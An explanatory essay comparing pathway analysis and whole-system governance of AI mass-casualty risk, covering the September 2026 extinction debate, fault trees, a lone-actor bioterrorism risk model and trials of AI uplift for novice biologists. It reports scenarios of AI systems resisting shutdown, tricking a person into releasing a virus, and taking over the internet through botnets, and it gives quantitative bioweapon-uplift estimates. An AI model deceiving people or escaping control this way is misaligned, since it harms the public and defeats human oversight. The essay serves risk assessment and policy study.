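# Assessing Separate Routes to Mass Casualties or Governing AI as a Whole: What Each Approach Can and Cannot Do

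## What are the two approaches, and why are they being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might contribute to mass casualties in several ways. An attacker might use it for help with a biological weapon. A government in a crisis might trust a mistaken AI-assisted warning and fire nuclear missiles. An AI system might also escape human control and do the harm itself, which some researchers expect and others regard as science fiction. People who want to reduce these dangers disagree about where to begin. Some take each route separately, assess whether it is feasible, and guard the steps where an attacker is easiest to stop. Others want to govern AI as a whole, through its models, its developers or the pace of development, whatever the route to harm.

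A pathway is a sequence of steps from a starting condition, such as a person with harmful intent, to a mass-casualty event, one that kills or injures very many people. In pathway analysis, an analyst breaks one pathway into its steps and judges how likely each step is and what would block it. The analyst hopes to find a chokepoint, a step that an attacker cannot easily avoid and that others can watch or block.

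Companies that make DNA to order sit at one such step. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary from September 2026, describes how researchers at Stanford University used an AI model of genetic sequences to create 16 new viruses. They sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which sent back the viruses in test tubes. An attacker who relied on the same kind of service would have to get an order past the company, so a rule could require companies to screen both the sequence and the customer. Such a rule would regulate DNA companies, not AI developers, and would also cover customers who had never used an AI model.

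Whole-system governance means rules aimed at AI models, their developers or the pace of development, whatever the route to harm. The case for it starts from the fact that the leading models are general-purpose AI. One model can draft a letter, fix a computer program and answer questions about virology, so the same product has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a rule could require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Other industries already use safety cases for this purpose. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment, and note that regulators often use it as the basis for approval. Stronger forms of whole-system governance would slow or halt AI development.

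The words "specific application" are a problem for the example. Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. On their account, a developer who declares a general-purpose model safe without saying for what use has not made a safety case. If they are right, a rule about whole models must be based on some list of uses and harms, and drawing up that list looks much like pathway analysis.

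### Feasibility, likelihood and regulation

When people argue about AI and mass death, they often conflate three questions: whether a given pathway is feasible, how likely harm is across all pathways, and what governments should regulate. Evidence that settles one may do little to settle the others.

In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others settled the question by calculating that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, holds this up as a model for AI. It argues that analysts should examine demonstrated capability, likelihood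 and consequence separately, because the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. But the physicists had the advantage of assessing one specific reaction whose physics they knew.

Overall likelihood is much harder to estimate. Proof that one pathway is closed removes only that pathway's share of the risk, and nobody can be sure that a list of pathways includes all the important ones (the completeness problem). *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) points out that an analyst also cannot simply multiply guesses about the steps, because the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose that two steps each have a one-in-ten chance of success. An attacker has a one-in-a-hundred chance of completing both if they are independent, but a chance closer to one in ten if the same skill determines success at both.

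Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and their estimates vary widely. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), nine expert forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. The two figures cover different outcomes and dates, but this probably does not explain the whole gap. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the odds at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

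The choice of what to regulate depends on cost, enforcement and coverage as much as on risk, so one person can favour pathway analysis for judging feasibility and whole-system governance for writing the rules. For example, an analyst might examine five pathways and find that hard physical steps block three of them, and that the same AI model would help an attacker with the other two. She might well decide that testing the model once before release is cheaper than guarding two separate industries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, reasoned along similar lines in an essay of 12 September 2026. One of his specific fears was that, within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of compromised computers under a single controller, but his remedy, to "pace the frontier", would apply to the whole industry.

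Sceptics about feasibility can still support strict regulation. Khlaaf and Myers West call the existential risks speculative, but they want AI in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet long-established safety standards, which they consider far stricter than the tests AI companies have proposed for themselves.

### Which harm, and who intends it

Extinction, the death of every human, is far more extreme than a mass-casualty event. In the study with 89 superforecasters, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population was 2.1%, more than five times the estimate for extinction. Even that threshold, 830 million of 8.3 billion people, is far higher than the death toll of most events that anyone would call mass-casualty. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the same distinction in a 2023 AFP story, which Prothom Alo published as *Will AI really destroy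 humanity?*. She could imagine someone working out how to spread a poison faster, but called the result "just a horrible, awful weapon" and not an existential threat.

Public statements often blur the line between mass casualties and extinction. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as warning that "most people could die", which would be the worst event in history but would still leave survivors. The difference matters for evidence because, as Davila Montenegro argues, proof that a system could contribute to a major cyberattack cannot establish the odds of extinction. It also matters for policy, because the case for a rule that would prevent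 a million deaths does not depend on any claim about extinction, which should reassure people who find extinction far-fetched.

The risks also differ in where the intent comes from. In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and AI helps. Analysts of misuse try to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have had. In loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and the system does damage by pursuing some goal. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI instructed to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories without any malice toward the people in its way. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, describe misuse as the nearer worry. Companies can still shut off a system that misbehaves, but the fear about loss of control is that future systems will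 resist.

The two kinds of harm can share steps. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much more capable and strategic AI tricking a human into making and releasing a virus. A company that screens DNA orders would then see much the same order as it would from a terrorist. The same check may therefore apply to both kinds of harm, at least where the AI still depends on human suppliers.

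Some harms fit neither description. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists three ways AI could already be making war more likely: arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. In each case, people make the fatal decision, and they can do so even if neither they nor the AI wanted a catastrophe at the start.

### The dispute of September 2026

People began to argue publicly about these distinctions after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the computing-heavy phase that gives a model its basic knowledge. He wrote on X that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct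 and that he personally put the chance above 10% within ten years. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Coxon complained about competitive pressure more than any particular act. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that companies in a race have to cut corners, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He raised whole-system measures, either pacing agreements between rival laboratories or a temporary ban on some advances in capability. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had given regulators nothing specific to act on, neither a project to shut down nor a law to pass. Coxon partly conceded the point about detail,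 writing in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story also carried by Scripps News, Brown (2026) reports how several researchers answered the question of how software would kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, asked for falsifiable claims, ones that evidence could show to be wrong. Otherwise, she said, they take on the nature of religious arguments. Her paper with Myers West gives the engineering argument that nobody can test a system against "catastrophe" until somebody has defined it and said how much risk is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about one death a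 year for every 10,000 people. He also held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that society decides how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that vague talk of extinction lets companies make that decision instead. A team from RAND, an American research organisation, is among those who have tried to provide testable claims. It treated the extinction claim as a hypothesis, as one of its members explained in Scientific American (2025).

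Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a pathogen to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings the whole thing down. His stronger point was that chemical weapons are rare even though blueprints for them are openly available on the internet. He credits this rarity to the laws and policing that control physical supplies. If a lack of knowledge was never the obstacle, a machine that supplies more knowledge may change less than people fear. In his view, loose talk is fine for a debate, but legislation needs a "chain of physical evidence" and measurable consequences.

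Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that asking for specific routes to mass casualties is the wrong request. He has offered some, including automated biological laboratories and robots that build more robots, but his case does not depend on them. He expects AI to reach recursive self-improvement, where it improves itself without human help, and then to find methods that humans cannot imagine. In his view, it would not have to hate anyone to kill people. If it had any goal that more computers would serve, and no reason to keep the planet habitable, people would die as a side effect. His reasoning is like that of a chess beginner who is confident of losing to a champion partly because the beginner cannot predict the champion's moves.

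Soares also argues against waiting for physical evidence. "At some point you silently cross the point of no return," he said of self-replicating robots, so people must stop before then. If he is right, a complete chain of evidence might arrive too late to use. His position still includes claims that people can investigate without knowing the route to mass casualties: that AI can improve itself without help, that its goals would be indifferent to human survival, and that great intelligence converts into physical power. The CNA commentary disputes the last claim, arguing that courts, protesters and planning permission restrain even very clever agents.

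Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) invites readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would board, and nobody would expect the passengers to explain which part was going to fail. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary objects to this kind of reasoning because the prospect of extinction can make almost any sacrifice to prevent it look tolerable, however weak the evidence. Khlaaf and Soares are closer on this issue than their exchange suggests, since neither thinks that the developers have shown their systems to be safe. Khlaaf wants them to show this for each use, against a limit that the public has set, while Soares thinks that no adequate demonstration will come in time for superintelligence.

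Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected from a different direction. He said that AI amplifies some dangers, but the material risk of nuclear war still lies with the weapons themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives the full argument. In November 1979, a training tape somehow ran on an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin writes that an AI working only from the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape feeds in exactly what an attack would. Such an error is more dangerous if a country keeps its missiles in vulnerable silos, because it may feel that it must fire on warning, before incoming warheads destroy them. Without silo missiles, that particular pressure disappears, whatever software reads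 the sensors. Lin does not say whether countries should give up their silos, but he expects governments to find missiles easier to limit by treaty than AI, since a satellite can watch the construction of a silo but cannot see what code a computer is running.

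## How is a single pathway to mass casualties analysed?

Lin's argument about missile silos is a small pathway analysis, since it concerns one route to nuclear war and a weak point in that route. A fuller analysis covers every step of a route and usually includes numbers.

The analyst first names an actor and an outcome. "Terrorists use AI to cause a disaster" is too vague, because a lone student and a state weapons programme face very different obstacles, and a disaster might mean ten deaths or ten million. She then lists the steps that the actor must complete and estimates the chance of success at each one, for an actor who has already completed the steps before it. The product of these chances is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of successes to expect:

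Expected successes per year = attempts per year × P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2), and so on.

Finally, she runs a sensitivity analysis, changing the estimates one at a time and then together to see which ones the answer depends on.

The words "given step 1" account for the dependence between steps that Davila Montenegro warns about. People who complete a hard first step are probably more skilled or more persistent than those who fail it.

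AI can affect several parts of the calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in which AI can change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the harm.

### Event trees, fault trees and reactors

Engineers developed event trees to analyse machines. An event tree starts from one event, such as a burst cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor, and works forward. The emergency cooling either starts or fails, and if it fails, the containment building either holds or leaks. Each possibility opens a branch, and each branch ends in an outcome. A pathway to mass casualties is the route through such a tree on which every safeguard fails.

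A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backward to its causes. It joins causes with AND where all of them must occur, and with OR where any one is enough. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND if the causes are independent, and can roughly add them at an OR if the probabilities are small.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies both diagrams to AI. Its example event tree begins with the release of a model that can create convincing phishing schemes, then branches on whether criminals adapt it. Its fault tree begins with a destabilised election and works back to causes such as persuasive fake media and human overseers who fail to spot it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the goal as a risk profile, such as the yearly probability of a particular failure, instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

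Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people on the study over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They could not measure the risk of a meltdown directly, because American reactors of the relevant types had run for some 200 reactor-years in total without a single melted core. But engineers did have some data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies failed, so the team estimated the risk by breaking a possible accident into these smaller failures.

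Rasmussen warned at the outset of "a significant lack of precision in our final result", but the published summary put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident, with 100 plants running, at one in five billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The study gave error margins of a factor of five either way on probabilities and a factor of four on consequences. But according to a later NRC history, the summary presented its low probabilities with an assurance that hid their uncertainty.

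Critics attacked the calculations, the data and the comparisons with other risks. In 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and called the peer review inadequate. But Wellock notes that the study had already identified key safety weaknesses behind that year's accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Its account of how reactors fail proved much more reliable than its headline risk estimate, and people who apply the method to AI should expect the same.

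### An invented example

Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt an attack with four steps: acquiring materials, building a weapon, escaping detection and using the weapon. All the numbers here are invented. The chances of success at the four steps, each given success at the earlier ones, are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each attempt therefore has a 0.0006 chance of success, and 20 attempts a year produce 0.012 successes on average, or about one every 83 years.

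| Change to the example | Expected successes per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 83 years |
| One step becomes twice as likely to succeed | 0.024 | 42 years |
| All four steps become half as likely again | 0.061 | 16 years |
| A safeguard halves the chance at two steps | 0.003 | 333 years |

A little help at every step can raise the overall risk more than a lot of help at one step. Raising the chance of success at each of the four steps by half multiplies the overall chance by about five, while doubling the chance at one step only doubles it. A general-purpose model might help a little at every step, so an analyst who tests it on a single step could miss most of its effect. The effects of safeguards also multiply, so two safeguards that each halve the risk can together cut it to a quarter.

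The table does not show which step was doubled, because doubling or halving a step has the same effect whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.1. But the steps differ in how far their probabilities can rise. A chance of 0.3 can rise by a factor of 3.3 at most, whereas a chance of 0.1 could rise tenfold. AI could therefore add most to the danger at the steps that stop most attackers today, if it can help with them at all.

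Suppose the analyst trusts each of her four chances only to within a factor of three, so that 0.1 might really be 0.03 or 0.3. If her errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. If they are also lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the spread on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of steps. Four steps double the spread, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9. The true rate could then be anywhere from one success in 750 years to one in nine years.

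The errors may not cancel, because an analyst who underrates attackers at one step may well underrate them at all four. The four factors of three then multiply to 81, and the range runs from one success in about 6,750 years to almost one a year.

### The lone actor and the epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is one of the most detailed public analyses of a single AI pathway. Righetti set out to estimate risk from the results of tests on AI models, such as how much more likely an epidemic is if a trial shows that AI enables more people to complete a laboratory task.

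He defines the actor as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The outcome is an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. He chose epidemics because they could kill far more people than most other attacks, and lone actors because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to increase their chances.

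The model multiplies six inputs:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. In his main AI scenario, a randomised trial has found that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding virology task, and a panel of judges has rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. His central estimates are below, with the figure for the AI scenario after an arrow where it differs.

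| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would then overcome other obstacles | about 65% | about 26% | about 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He estimates that an attack has about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. To combine the inputs, he ran 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every input from its range of uncertainty.

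In the model, about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack without AI, the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, and expected deaths are 2,000 a year. In the AI scenario, these figures rise to 981,000 people, about 1% and 14,000 deaths. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable belong to groups whose members very rarely attempt an attack. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the chance would rise to 1.3% and expected deaths to 52,000.

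Righetti's 90% intervals for the yearly chance of an epidemic are very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty concerns inputs that AI changes little or not at all in this scenario, such as how deadly an epidemic would be. An error in these inputs moves both totals in the same direction, so the sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either total. The overlap between the intervals therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference.

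Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's draft and then made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to his figures, but he acknowledges that reading the draft first may have anchored them. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal, and for some inputs one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's.

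Righetti also varied the inputs for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who would try, to one in a million, left them below 33,000. Raising both pushed them above 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier and more people try because they hear about this, an analyst who studies only the first effect will badly underestimate the danger.

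The share of people who would try is also one of the inputs with the weakest evidence. Righetti estimated a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year from past interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and about 0.1 from attempts to assassinate American presidents. In a separate survey, forecasters' figures for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100. Public records may miss many cases. For one toxin, they show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they believed the true number was above ten a year.

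He acknowledges other limits. The model leaves out states, larger groups and every other kind of weapon, so he suggests reading it as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at this level. It also leaves out new safeguards that developers or governments might add in response. His estimate that 20% of attacks would become epidemics is hard for outsiders to check because it relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive.

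### Why test the whole chain?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that research on AI and biological weapons had focused on too little of the pathway to harm. The pathway they describe runs from a malicious intention to an idea, then to biological data, a live organism, growth and testing, and finally release. Most of the studies they reviewed examined whether AI helped people gather information and write plans, which are early steps. A person with good information still needs materials, practical skills and a laboratory, and nobody is harmed until the release. They therefore recommend that specialists in biology and risk management help assess how AI affects each stage.

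Their finding that AI models posed no immediate risk dates from early 2025, and developers have long since surpassed the models it covered. The argument about method does not depend on that finding.

The arithmetic only partly supports the argument. Hard later steps keep the total risk low, but they do not necessarily reduce the proportional effect of help with an early one. In the invented example, the last three steps stop 998 of every 1,000 attackers who reach them, but doubling the chance of completing the first step still doubles the number of successful attacks. Help with information would matter less if information were already easy to get, since a chance of 0.9 can rise by only a ninth. Xing makes essentially this point about chemical weapons, whose blueprints anyone can find. Such help would also matter less if the people AI helps through the first step were less skilled at the later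 ones than other attackers. Both are plausible, and only research on the later steps can show how large these effects are.

Whole-chain analysis is not always reassuring. Righetti did roughly what Peppin and colleagues recommend and found a substantial increase in risk, largely because the AI in his scenario teaches practical laboratory skills as well as supplying facts. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's figure is 89,000, but his range begins at 23,000, so the two sides disagree less about how many people already have this capability than their conclusions might suggest.

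### What can a policymaker do with the result?

A policymaker can check the premises one at a time. Khlaaf asked for claims that evidence could disprove, and a pathway model contains several. For example, someone who doubts that 1% of science graduates could succeed in a laboratory can propose a trial, and someone who thinks DNA companies already catch dangerous orders can ask for a supervised test of their screening. Righetti published an interactive version of his model, so sceptics can enter their own numbers and see whether the conclusion still holds.

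She can also find out what experts disagree about. Righetti mentions two scholars, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models. From the totals alone, she could see only that one was more pessimistic than the other. Comparing their inputs may show that they agree about the engineering but disagree about how many terrorists would attempt an attack. Better laboratory tests would not settle that disagreement, but intelligence agencies might have useful evidence.

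The most practical result is a ranking of safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for total damage and still agree on which measures reduce it most. If the correct number of attempts in the invented example were 200 a year instead of 20, every total in the table would be ten times too low, but a safeguard that cuts the risk to a quarter would still be better than one that cuts it in half.

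A policymaker needs the totals, not just a ranking, to judge whether even the best safeguard is worth its cost. Righetti uses such a total when he values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his AI scenario at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per life. He concludes that this meets the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework, and he recommends targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. But the model's estimates vary more than a hundredfold, so another reader could reasonably want stronger or weaker measures.

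### Invented precision and hidden links

Multiplying guesses together can produce a figure that looks like a measurement. Wellock recounts that in the 1960s American nuclear officials obtained two estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident. A contractor with little operating data estimated no more than one accident in 500 years of operation. The second estimate mixed judgement with failure data, and even its most pessimistic figure was one accident in 100 million years. The regulators' staff decided that the estimates were useless.

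A dispute a few years later concerned reactors that fail to shut down after a routine fault. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the regulators, called this "nonsense". Outside experts put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

E. P. Epler, a safety consultant, had estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in every 1,000 demands. His figure allowed for common causes, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that disables the backups along with the main system. One such defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. If five backups each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, all five fail together once in a quadrillion demands. But if they share a defect that disables them all once in 10,000 demands, the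 system will fail at least that often, however many backups the engineers add.

An AI model can also be a common cause of this kind. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is "rarely justified" because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Righetti's reviewers made a related point about the human attackers in his model, that anyone able to succeed in the laboratory is probably more capable than average outside it. To keep the model simple, he used his judgement to raise his estimates for the later step instead of building the link into the equations.

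That choice was defensible because links take a lot of work to model. Five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45, and analysts have to estimate how strongly the inputs in each pair vary together. They can draw these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event depends on others, but they still have to estimate the probabilities. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

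Analysts have little experience against which to check their estimates. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but no AI-assisted epidemic has occurred, and the analysis is meant to prevent one. Some researchers fill the gaps by asking language models to play the part of human experts. This costs little, but the estimates of AI's danger then come from the same kind of system being assessed.

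### Attackers who change route

The reactor engineers' method has no natural place for a terrorist who, unlike a failed valve, might look for another way to cause harm. Jackson and colleagues note that most models of AI risk describe one likely attack against one fixed set of defences, while real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

In the invented example, the safeguard that halves the chance of success at two steps cuts the chance of success per attempt from 0.0006 to 0.00015, and the expected number of successes from 0.012 a year to 0.003. Suppose that half of the 20 groups notice the safeguard and move to another route, where each attempt has a 0.0004 chance of success. The ten that stay produce 0.0015 expected successes a year and the ten that move produce 0.004, for a total of 0.0055. The safeguard has then roughly halved the danger instead of cutting it to a quarter,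 and an analyst who watched only the original route would have missed most of the remaining danger.

Attackers who struggle with one method may switch to another. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed several times to make biological weapons and then produced a chemical one. Righetti estimates that, of the people willing to spend a month on a biological attack, only about a third would persist for three months and 8% for a year, plausibly because easier methods such as conventional explosives are available. To raise the success rate of novices substantially, AI would therefore have to help people who would otherwise give up after a few months, as well as the few who would persist for years.

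Analysts can update their models more often, or simulate attackers and defenders who react to one another, though simulations need still more uncertain inputs. Policymakers can also favour safeguards at steps that several routes share, so that attackers gain less by switching. They should also consider what attackers would switch to, because a safeguard that pushes someone from a contagious virus to explosives may save many thousands of lives even though it doesn't prevent the attack.

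## What has this kind of analysis shown about AI and biological weapons?

Biological weapons are the best-studied pathway from AI to mass casualties. Researchers can test parts of this pathway safely, because a beginner needs many of the same laboratory skills to make a harmless virus as to make a dangerous one. Pathway analysis therefore has a better chance of settling arguments about AI here than on other pathways.

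Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagreed with early sceptics who argued that chatbots could only repeat what a search engine would find. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in February 2026, he saw "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting one assembled answer and searching for the pieces. AI models had also begun to beat biologists on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti's essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew how much such a model would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Righetti's estimates of epidemic risk depended on the answer, and in the summer of 2025 he helped to run a trial to find out.

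### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier publicly available hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

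Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods to follow and which materials to request. They could read online forums but could not ask anyone for help. The AI group used the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

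Three of the five tasks formed the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
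| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core workflow. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

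The AI group looks better on partial progress. Active Site counts it ahead on 16 of 17 intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues, who divide the work more finely, count 21 of 22. The one exception is the end of the DNA task. The steps within a task are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead on every step that follows. Being ahead on 16 of 17 steps is therefore weaker evidence than getting at least 16 heads in 17 tosses of a fair coin, which would happen only about once in 7,300 tries. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for the order of the steps, and it gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people to get further.

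The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also succeeded more often, 69% against 55%, but the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). That comparison deserves less weight, because people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random sample of those who began it, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

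### Could the trial have missed a doubling?

The study could easily have missed an effect. The AI group's success rate on the core workflow was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

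The trial had too few successes to narrow this range. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual planning formula, a trial would need at least 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

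The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is more useful for planning the next trial than as a finding.

On either analysis, the trial makes it unlikely that AI's effect was much larger than 2.6-fold. In absolute terms, a standard calculation from the counts suggests that AI enabled at most about seven more people in every hundred to complete the core workflow. Righetti's AI scenario assumed an extra ten in every hundred science graduates. Beginners with eight weeks and mid-2025 models had probably not reached that level.

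### A fourfold gain at the computer

A study published in the same month seems to point the other way. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer ("in silico"), some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

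These gains can sound larger than they are. One of the sets came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 hard troubleshooting questions. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 Hindustan Times feature, reports that experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while beginners with AI scored 28% and so were still wrong most of the time. The comparison may also have been uneven, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the beginners had ample time.

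The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the same test without human help. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on many of their problem sets, so beginners often lost marks because they failed to get, or to accept, a model's best answer. If people learn to use the models better, the gain could grow even without a new model.

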